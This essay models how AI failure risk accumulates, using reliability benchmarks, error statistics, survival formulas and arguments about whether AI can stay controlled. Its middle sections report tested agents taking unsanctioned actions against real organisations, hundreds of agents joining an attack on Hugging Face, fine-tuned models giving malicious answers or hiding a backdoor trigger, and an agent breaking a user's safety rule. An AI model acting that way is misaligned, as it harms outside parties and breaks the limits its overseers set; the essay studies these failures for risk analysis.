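A state risk recurs for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. Natural disasters are a state risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of such disasters causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If the chance were exactly 1 in 870,000, humanity would have an 89% chance of surviving natural disasters for 100,000 years. Nuclear war is also a state risk because the danger continues while countries keep the weapons, though the level of danger changes.

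Whether faster technological progress is dangerous depends on where the risk comes from. If a stage of technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, spending 200 years in it gives an 18% chance of catastrophe, and spending 100 years gives 9.5%. Staying in it forever makes catastrophe certain. If the danger comes from developing the next technology, stopping avoids it. Going faster may then raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how speed affects the danger of each step.

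Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat an economic model of AI risk by Jones as a transition model, in which faster development leaves the total risk unchanged. Similarly, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk over the next century should not simply be repeated for every century, because most of that risk comes from AI, which he puts at about 10%. Compounding the full 1 in 6 over ten centuries gives a 16% chance of survival. If humanity faces the AI risk only once and the remaining risk, about 7.4%, recurs independently every century, the chance is 42%.

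Treating AI as a transition risk assumes that the danger ends once humanity has built the first very powerful system and survived. One argument for this is that a first system with good goals could stop later dangerous ones. It might also reduce other risks, which would end the time of perils. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too large a question, although at least one critic considers it the strongest argument for a safer future.

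AI could also remain a state risk. Each new generation of systems might bring another chance of disaster, as with repeated releases of SketchyBot, or people might misuse systems that are safe in themselves. A protective AI would have to keep its values and its control for as long as humanity depended on it. Even a tiny independent chance of failure each year would be a background risk that eventually ended its protection.

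## What repeated runs show about AI errors

Researchers can't rerun human history, but they can give an AI system the same task many times from the same starting point. Let p be the system's success rate on a particular task, and S the average of p over all tasks. If every try at every task had the same independent chance of success, the system would pass a share S^k of the tasks on all k tries. If p varies from task to task, and the tries are independent once the task is fixed, that share is instead

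E[p^k]

where E is the average over tasks. This is the mixture formula for survival, with tries in place of steps. It is never lower than S^k, and the gap between the two depends on how much p differs between tasks.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the share of tasks passed on every try as a measure of reliability. In its tests, an agent handles customer-service requests from a second language model that plays the customer, and passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed 61% of the retail tasks on one try, according to Khanal and colleagues, and about 25% on all eight. If every try had an independent 61% chance of passing, GPT-4o would have passed only about 2% of tasks on all eight. Much of its error therefore came from particular tasks, which it tended to fail repeatedly, while it passed others almost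 every time.

Eight tries are too few to show where the share of tasks passed every time would level off. GPT-4o may have passed a quarter of the tasks every time and had a 48% chance of passing each of the others on any try. It would then pass 61% of tasks on one try, 25% on all eight and still 25% on all 100. A Beta distribution for p can also match the first two figures, but it gives only about 7% for 100 tries. As with the medical plateaus, only a longer record can distinguish the two models.

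The chance of eight successes is 25% for someone who sends the same task eight times, but only 2% for someone who sends eight different tasks picked at random from a large pool, because each new task brings a new value of p. Errors tied to particular tasks therefore don't stop risk from compounding as new tasks arrive. Survival can level off across different tasks only if the chance of failure depends on a fixed property of the model or its setup.

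### Results from 2026

*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work in software products and gives no partial credit. Its best agent, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.79% per try. It passed 58.82% of the tasks on all three tries and 87.62% on at least one. These three figures are enough to work out the full breakdown:

| Successes in three tries | Kimi-K3 | Independent tries |
|---|---|---|
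| 3 | 58.8% | 40.2% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 42.8% |
| 1 | 12.7% | 15.2% |
| 0 | 12.4% | 1.8% |

The correlation between two tries at the same task is 0.50, so retrying helps much less than it would if the tries were independent. Three tries leave 12.4% of the tasks unsolved, compared with 1.8% under independence. GPT-5.5 had a lower average success rate than Kimi-K3 but still passed 57.59% of the tasks on all three tries, so its errors also repeated far more than independence predicts.

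Other results show that the random part is large too. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, the share of tasks passed on all five tries differs by up to 44 percentage points between models, but the share passed at least once in five tries differs by only 7. If every error were repeatable, a model would pass the same tasks on each try, and the two ranges would be equal. Random errors produce this kind of contrast. A model with a 60% chance of passing each task would pass all five tries 8% of the time and at least one 99% of the time. For a model with a 90% chance, the figures would be 59% and almost 100%.

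In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found no sign of repeatable errors. On travel bookings, agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and succeeded twice on 75.0% of tasks, close to the 76.6% expected if failures were independent. These figures imply that no travel task failed twice, because for the same number of failures, a double failure would have left more tasks with two successes. The same is true of the customer-support and online-shopping tasks. But this is weak evidence either way, because Gupta used only five tasks in each area and ran each version twice, which produced too few failures for a repeat to be likely.

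A much larger test comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, namely 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which calls for web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench. They measure outcome consistency as the average of (2p - 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and zero if the agent passes half the time. (With five runs, the observed share can't be exactly half, so even a task with a true rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average.)

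Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more.

Low consistency is compatible with the τ-bench result, because an agent can be too erratic to rely on and still repeat its failures far more often than chance would produce. Kimi-K3's figures on *E-Bench*, for example, imply a consistency of 0.62, whereas independent tries with the same average success would give 0.23.

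### What counts as the same task

Some repeatable failures come from the benchmark, because a correct solution fails every time if the answer key is wrong. An earlier check found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Accuracy was considerably higher on those 26 than on the full set, but consistency didn't reliably improve. The 25% figure for GPT-4o comes from the retail tasks, which the check didn't cover, but similar errors there would also make failures look more repeatable than they are.

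How random the errors look also depends on what the tester holds fixed. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding differences and server load. The researchers point out that agents could be less reliable at the usual, higher temperatures than these tests suggest.

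Customers also phrase their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the agents' instructions and found that sensitivity to wording varied widely between models. In Gupta's tests, changes such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. An agent that reliably passes a task in one wording may fail it in another, so for a service with many users, part of the error that looked fixed in the laboratory varies from request to request.

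The same issue arises when an operator restarts a failed run partway through. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They looked for the earliest fault that contributed to each failure and judged whether restoring the agent to its state just before that fault would have been enough to prevent the failure. They judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would carry out again.

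A language model made these judgements by reading the records, and nobody restarted the runs. A restarted agent might choose a different plan by chance, so the 56 may include some failures that a few restarts would have avoided.

The median fault came 18% of the way through a run. With the same constant hazard in every run, the median would be that early only if about 98% of runs failed. Either the hazard falls during a run, or the agents had almost no chance at many of these tasks from the start, which is the selection effect described earlier.

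### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the repeatable and random parts of error directly. They want to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They start from a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer to a question and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same errors every time and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction.

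The measure has a simple form when each task is either passed or failed. If the success rate on a task is p, the error is 1 - p, the squared bias is (1 - p)², and the variance is p(1 - p). Over many tasks,

error-incoherence = E[p(1 - p)] / (1 - S)

and the correlation between two tries at the same task is 1 minus error-incoherence divided by S. For Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench*, error-incoherence is 37%, so nearly two thirds of its error is repeatable. If its tries were independent with the same success rate on every task, error-incoherence would equal that rate, 74%.

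Hägele and colleagues used this version for coding tasks, scoring each automated test of the model's code as a pass or a fail. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, coding and safety questions, usually with at least 30 answers to each question.

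Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer. They compared questions by the average length of a model's reasoning. Harder questions usually take longer, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

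Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons for longer on its own, the extra length may therefore be a sign that the task is hard for it, rather than a cause of its inconsistent answers.

Averaging several answers reduced random error but not repeatable error. For o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. As with voting among samples, averaging improves reliability only until the repeatable errors are all that remain. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for many actions because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

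The results for larger models are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. In these models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

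### Objections to the conclusion

The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the finding on longer reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. Longer reasoning would then come with more scattered answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out.

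In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM disputes the claim about size. He argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For the Gemma 3 family, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

RobertM also objects to drawing conclusions about safety from a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, yet it would hardly ever be wrong and could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. Measured trends are useful, but these concern questions with known correct answers, and extrapolating them to the goals of much more capable systems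 needs further evidence.

Another reply on the authors' behalf acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. It described the subject more narrowly as the consistency of errors across samples, and noted that the paper did not study whether errors within a single run are correlated. Correlation within a run matters just as much for survival over many steps.

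Another reason not to treat high error-incoherence as evidence against a latent flaw is that, in the pass-or-fail version, a task that a model fails on 1% of tries has an error-incoherence of 99%, whatever causes the failures. A flaw that has been in the model since training and causes failures on 1% of tries would produce the same figure. Repeated runs of one model can show how often it fails, but not whether another model trained in the same way would have the flaw.

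### A flaw from training that shows only sometimes

Emergent misalignment is a clear example of such a flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans.

The rate of misaligned answers depended strongly on the questions. It was about 20% on eight selected questions and about 6% on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

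In the two-case model, training determines whether the flaw is present, and the choice of questions determines h, the hazard of a flawed system. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has the flaw. Reducing that to 0.1% takes 22 clean answers if a flawed system would misbehave on 20% of questions, and 77 if it would misbehave on 6%. These numbers assume a different question each time, as in the adversarial questions example.

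Errors that share a cause can look random. On a question that a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of the time, error-incoherence would be 80%, even though all the bad answers come from the same training, which every copy of the model inherits. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when the request contained a trigger, so good answers without the trigger could not rule out the flaw.

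### Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

More serious failures occurred in July 2026, when some agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on cybersecurity challenges took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. It had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains. The attempts failed, and AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports no known real-world harm.

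If the 19 actions had been spread at random over the 122 runs, they would have affected about 18 runs on average, and the chance of their affecting 10 or fewer would have been less than one in ten million. The actions were clearly not independent events with the same probability in every run, but there are at least two ordinary reasons for that.

Differences between the seven models used in the runs could account for most of the clustering. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. How surprising this is depends on how many runs each model had. If each had about 17, scattering 17 actions at random over the Mythos 5 runs would affect about 11 of them, which is close to the actual nine. If Mythos 5 had 40 runs, the expected number would be 14.

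The other reason is that actions within a run are linked. An agent that has begun to pursue a real target is likely to take further actions against it. Estimates of the time to the first failure should therefore use the 10 runs (8.2%) rather than the 19 actions.

Even 8.2% is an average over very different models, so compounding it would be a mistake for someone who picks one model and keeps it. Suppose again that the runs were split equally and that each model's observed rate is its true rate. A user who picks one of the seven models at random and runs it ten times on the same kind of challenge then has about a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action, while compounding the pooled rate gives 43%. The 79% is probably too high because it assumes that the five models with clean records have zero risk. A model with a 10% risk per run would still have about a 17% chance of completing 17 runs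 without an incident.

The runs may also have influenced one another. According to Scientific American, some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. If any later agent did, contagion between runs was also a factor.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

Contagion between agents is harder to rule out in a larger incident. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that July. So many similar failures at once might suggest a common cause, such as shared weights or a shared task.

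But the agents were exchanging messages. Some may have joined only because others had already started or had shared what they found, so the 58% participation rate doesn't measure the chance that a copy working alone would attack. The incident is closer to one observation of a connected group than to 1,200 observations of separate agents. A common cause may well have started the attack, and communication may have spread it.

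An experiment could separate shared causes of misbehavior from contagion by giving the same task to copies of an AI model that cannot contact each other. The share that misbehaved would measure the effect of what the copies have in common, and any increase after the experimenters allowed messages would measure contagion.

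## Choosing a model for a deployed AI system

A company that runs an AI system for customers can't use either survival model as it stands, because some possible causes of failure are set during training and others change from one job to the next. To forecast the first irreversible failure, the company has to sort these causes by how often they change.

### Five levels of change

| Level | What stays the same | What brings a new draw | How to check |
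|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Data sources, rewards, safety training | A new method | Train several versions the same way and look for the same flaw |
| Model version | The weights | A release with new weights | Give several versions the same jobs in the same setting |
| Deployment setting | Instructions, tools, permissions, type of customer | A new tool or a new group of customers | Run one version in several settings |
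| Task | The request and its difficulty | The next request | Run many tasks several times each |
| Single run | Nothing beyond that run | Every attempt | Repeat one task from the same starting point |

Evidence about training methods is the hardest to get. A developer who has trained five versions in the same way has only five observations of the method, even if each version has done a million jobs. A flaw that appears in all five is probably caused by the method, while a flaw that appears in only one is more likely caused by chance events during training.

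Running more copies of one model version increases the number of jobs done, but the copies all share the same weights, so they add no independent chances of a flaw in those weights. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls such copies clones of each other. If the copies don't influence one another, a thousand copies doing ten jobs each carry the same risk from a flaw in the weights as one copy doing 10,000 jobs.

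The order of averaging matters at every level. Suppose the training method M never changes, each version V lasts for k jobs, and P is a version's chance of failing on a randomly chosen job. Then

S(n) = E_M[(E_V[(1 - P)^k])^(n/k)]

The average over versions is inside the outer power because each new version is a new draw, while the average over methods is outside it because the same method applies throughout. P already averages over tasks and runs because they change with every job.

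### Keeping a version or replacing it

Suppose a version has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail on one job in a thousand. Every version also has a background risk of one in a million per job. The risk of failure on the first job is then about 0.0051%.

Compounding that figure over 10,000 jobs gives a survival probability of 60%. The formula for a latent flaw with background risk gives the correct figure, about 94%. Almost every flawed version fails within the 10,000 jobs, which lowers survival by five percentage points, and background risk lowers it by about one more. Over a million jobs, background risk brings survival down to about 35%, while compounding the first-job risk would give about 7 in 10^23.

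Suppose the company replaces the version every 10,000 jobs. If each new version is an independent draw and nobody tests it first, the chance of getting through 20 versions is 0.94^20, or about 29%. Keeping the first version for the same 200,000 jobs gives a 78% chance.

Versions that share a training method have correlated risks. Suppose the method has a 2.5% chance of putting the flaw in every version, and otherwise each version independently has a 2.56% chance of the flaw. Any single version still has a 5% chance of being flawed, but the correlation raises survival over 20 versions to 47%. If all of the risk comes from the method, survival is 78%, the same as for keeping one version.

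Testing can help even more. Suppose the developer runs each version on 3,000 test jobs where failures do no harm, and discards any version that fails. A flawed version passes 5% of the time, so the chance that a released version has the flaw drops to 0.26%.

| Policy over 200,000 jobs | Survival |
|---|---|
| Keep the first version, untested | 78% |
| Keep the first version, after 3,000 clean tests | 82% |
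| 20 independent versions, untested | 29% |
| 20 versions, half of the flaw risk shared | 47% |
| 20 versions, all of the flaw risk shared | 78% |
| 20 independent versions, 3,000 clean tests each | 78% |
| 20 independent versions, unlimited tests, one flaw in five invisible to them | 66% |

More tests of the same kind can't improve on the last row, because every new version brings another 1% chance of a flaw that those tests can't reveal.

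Replacing a version also means losing the evidence from its record. After 10,000 clean jobs, the probability that the first version has the flaw is about 1 in 420,000. Its risk over the next 10,000 jobs is about 1%, compared with 5.9% for an untested successor. A replacement can still be worthwhile if it is better in some other way. With half the background risk, an untested successor has an 86% chance of completing the remaining 190,000 jobs without failure, compared with 83% for the old version. But the company would lose this advantage if it replaced the successor after another 10,000 jobs.

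### Inputs, opponents and memory

These figures assume that a version that is sound today will stay sound. One reason to doubt this is that customers and their requests change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that a system can pass every test in a suite and still have an undetected failure just outside it, even if the suite keeps growing. This does not show how likely such a failure is.

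A forecaster can treat each new kind of input as a new draw of the deployment setting. Suppose every 10,000 jobs bring a new group of customers, and each group has an independent 1% chance of exposing a weakness that soon causes a failure. The chance of surviving a million jobs then falls from 35% to about 13%. The drop is smaller if new kinds of input become rarer over time.

Attackers who search for a flaw are a bigger problem. If one input in a billion triggers a flaw, ordinary customers have only a 0.001% chance of triggering it in 10,000 jobs. An attacker who studies the system may find the trigger much sooner, and can then use it against every copy. Yampolskiy said in 2024 that attackers "only need to find one exploit" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*).

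The latent-flaw model can also describe opponents searching for flaws, but the flaw probability q must then include every flaw they could find, even one that ordinary use would almost never trigger. If 60% of versions have such a flaw, the probability of surviving a long search levels off at 40% or less, and a clean record with ordinary customers does little to raise that probability. If opponents keep getting better at searching, a version that was safe from last year's opponents may not be safe from this year's, and the probability of survival may never level off.

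The system itself can also change, even if its weights stay the same. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that receive a safety rule and later return to the task it covers. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting any email, then asks it to resume the cleanup after a long conversation about other things. Across 103 scenarios, the researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the later request repeated the rule. After a long conversation with no reminder, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. In each of the other three combinations, it did so in 1.0% of runs.

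The increase seems to come mostly from particular scenarios. Shen and colleagues ran each scenario five times and compared runs with and without a reminder. In 11.5% of the 515 pairs, the agent was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. The 95% interval is 6.4% to 17.1%, nearly twice as wide as it would be if the pairs were independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between repetitions of the same scenario. An operator whose customers keep sending the same few requests could therefore see a violation rate far above or below the average.

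Repeating the rule is an easy remedy. Shen and colleagues also built a system that finds old rules, puts them back into the current request and checks proposed actions before they take effect. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% if the runs are independent, or up to 2.9% if the five repetitions of each scenario count as a single observation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still fail, for instance by not finding the relevant rule.

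Further training is a more serious change because it alters the weights. *Designing for perpetual control* considers whether a machine that keeps modifying itself as it learns must eventually become unsafe if only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of changes are safe. The answer depends on the chance that each actual change is unsafe, and on whether anyone catches an unsafe change before it does harm. The fraction of safe sequences isn't enough to determine this. Most random edits to a working program would break it, but programmers maintain programs for years because they don't choose edits at random.

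### Whether a learned system can be flawless

A hazard of exactly zero may be impossible for a system that learns from data. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that near-perfect behaviour is extremely rare among all the ways a system could behave. It also shows why a very low error rate may not be enough. In its example, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe on each, would cause a catastrophe every 11.6 days on average.

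The calculation is correct if every decision has that risk, but most of a real system's decisions probably can't cause a catastrophe. The rarity argument has the same weakness as the argument about safe sequences of changes, because training does not pick a behaviour at random from all possible behaviours.

Survival can stay level for a long time even if no version is flawless. If the best 95% of versions have a hazard of one in a hundred million instead of zero, the figures in the worked example hardly change, because the background risk is a hundred times larger. A hazard of one in a million would double the background risk and cut survival over a million jobs from 35% to about 13%.

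The plateau does disappear if flaws come in every size. Suppose a version's hazard per job is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between one in a billion and one in a thousand. With no background risk, survival is about 79% after 10,000 jobs, 62% after 100,000 and 46% after a million. Each tenfold increase in jobs lowers survival by about 17 percentage points. So the objection matters most when a developer can't say whether small flaws are much rarer than large ones.

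### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy argues that no amount of care can keep a sufficiently advanced AI system safe forever. He compares permanent control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses all humans in every domain, to perpetual motion. *Why They Disagree* (2025) divides his argument into eight premises, including these:

- AI systems keep learning and will eventually modify themselves, and they interact with malevolent people.
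- An existential catastrophe allows no second chance.
- Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.
- Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.

None of the eight is about how quickly the risk changes over time, but the conclusion depends on it. Shen and colleagues state the missing premise explicitly in their version of the argument, which they prove. Failure is certain eventually if the hazard always stays at or above a series of minimum values whose sum is infinite, so staying above zero is not enough. This condition restates the earlier test for lasting survival. A latent flaw alone doesn't meet it, because the flaw's forecast hazards have a finite sum.

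Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that mathematical proofs of safety might get us to 99.9% but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into a problem. That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions, but the risk depends on what the 99.9% measures. If it is the reliability of each decision, the system will fail almost immediately. If it is the probability that the proof is correct, and a correct proof rules out failure, the risk is at most 0.1% however many decisions the system makes.

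Part of his case is about systems for which no proof would stay valid. He accepts that engineers can verify small, fixed programs, but not that they can verify software that keeps rewriting its own code and could store parts of it elsewhere. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) similarly separates bugs in a system's construction from bugs that appear later, for example through a hardware fault. Construction bugs are latent flaws, while bugs that appear later are a background risk and so can meet the condition under which failure is certain.

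Yampolskiy also appeals to history, proposing a "Fundamental Thesis of Security" that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should just wait longer. No finite record could refute this thesis. Mind Matters (2020) similarly claims that every solution in the history of safety technology has eventually failed. The history is good evidence that complex systems keep having faults, but weaker evidence about irreversible failure, because people survived those faults and repaired many of them.

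A better reason to expect the hazard to stay high is that safety may not keep up with capability. Yampolskiy says that ten times the computing power makes AI systems more capable, but ten times the money would not give a safety organisation ten times the results. *AI Safety* (2024) adds that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is harder to achieve than harm is to cause, and that an even balance between the two would still fluctuate at random.

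Random fluctuation is decisive only if safety's lead over danger is as likely to grow as to shrink. Suppose the lead starts at ten points and changes by one point a year. If the odds are even, it will certainly reach zero at some point. If it has a 55% chance of growing each year, the chance that it ever reaches zero is 13%.

The rate of improvement matters just as much for a series of AI systems in which each designs the next. The table shows the chance of getting through many generations if the first carries a 5% risk:

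| Risk in generation k | 20 generations | 1,000 generations | 1,000,000 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 36% | 5 in 10^23 | practically zero | 0 |
| 5% divided by k | 83% | 69% | 49% | 0 |
| Half that of the generation before | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, Yampolskiy is right that failure is eventually certain, but there is about an even chance that it takes more than a million generations. His conclusion is therefore persuasive for an unlimited period in which systems keep changing and safety does not steadily improve, but much less informative about the next ten years. The evidence doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. His own estimate of a more than 99% chance that AI causes extinction doesn't show this either. He told The Great Simplification that the estimate simply expresses the impossibility of control.

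His alternative, a ban on general superintelligence, would also have to last forever. If a ban had an independent 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. A ban could still be safer, but the argument that everything eventually fails can't show that, because it applies to both options.

### The case for a one-off outcome

The opposite view is that the danger from an advanced AI system comes mostly at the start, as in the earlier example where chance settles the system's values when it is switched on. A commenter on *the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying*, the post that introduced SketchyBot, works on keeping software services running and reports that most of the risk comes when someone first turns on new hardware or code.

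Another argument is that a system with a goal has a reason to keep it, since a later version with different goals would not finish pursuing it. If capable systems protect their goals in this way, values that start out good would remain good, and the outcome would depend on a single draw of initial values.

This argument is plausible for a system that has stable goals and can protect them, but it doesn't rule out honest mistakes. A well-meaning system that upgrades itself or builds a successor could get the successor's values wrong, just as human developers could. It might also face a rare situation in which its values lead it to make a serious mistake. The one-off model therefore requires these later risks to be very small or to shrink quickly, while Yampolskiy's argument requires the opposite.

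Today's systems fit the one-off model only until someone changes the weights or the setting, which companies do regularly.

### Reporting a forecast when q is unknown

In the worked example, q was 5%, but a developer may have little basis for choosing any figure for a real system. Lohn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in May 2026, recommends that policymakers who ask experts for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

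Lohn illustrates the approach with a die. One face has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The *Belief* in a star, which counts only the evidence for it, is 1/6. The *Plausibility*, which is 1 minus the evidence against it, is 4/6. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star, but that figure alone would not show how much is unknown.

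The answers to the two questions can be written as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. According to Lohn's calculations, two groups that give probabilities of 25% and 0.1% could still agree about the case for danger, with the same Belief of 0.05%, if the first group had much less evidence against catastrophe.

The method can also be applied to q. Suppose an assessor puts 2% on evidence that a version has the flaw, 70% on evidence that it doesn't, and 28% on ignorance. Belief in the flaw is then 2% and Plausibility is 30%. Lohn's formula for a single probability divides 2% by 72%, which gives 2.8% and drops the ignorance entirely. If the assessor uses 2% and 30% as a range for q instead, the worked example gives these results:

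| Forecast | Survival if q = 2% | Survival if q = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One version, 10,000 jobs | 97% | 69% |
| One version, 200,000 jobs | 80% | 57% |
| 20 independent untested versions, 200,000 jobs | 55% | 0.07% |
| One version, 1,000,000 jobs | 36% | 26% |

Uncertainty about q matters far more if the company keeps replacing the version. A forecast for 200,000 jobs that gives a range for q but omits the replacement policy is therefore nearly useless.

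Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined estimates from experts who disagree. Different rules for combining estimates can also give very different answers. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, and neither admits any ignorance, the combined Plausibility is 4.2% under one standard rule and 32% under another. Experts have also had less practice with these measures than with probabilities, so their estimates may be less accurate.

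The forecast also needs a time limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no oversight method with finite power can certify absolute safety over an unlimited period, but that an efficient method exists for a fixed number of steps. This result limits what anyone can prove and is not evidence that a system will fail, but it is a good reason to promise safety for 10,000 jobs rather than indefinitely.

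Whether the choice of model matters also depends on the kind of loss. In the worked example with q at 5%, the expected number of failures in 10,000 jobs is 0.51 if the company can repair each one and carry on. As with the 1,000 copies, both models give the same figure. If the first failure would be a disaster, the risk of one is 6% with the latent flaw and 40% with independent jobs.

A report on this system might therefore read: "If its weights, tools and customers stay the same, this version has a 69% to 97% chance of completing 10,000 jobs without an irreversible failure. The range reflects a 2% to 30% chance that this version has a serious flaw. Each untested replacement would introduce the risk of a serious flaw again."
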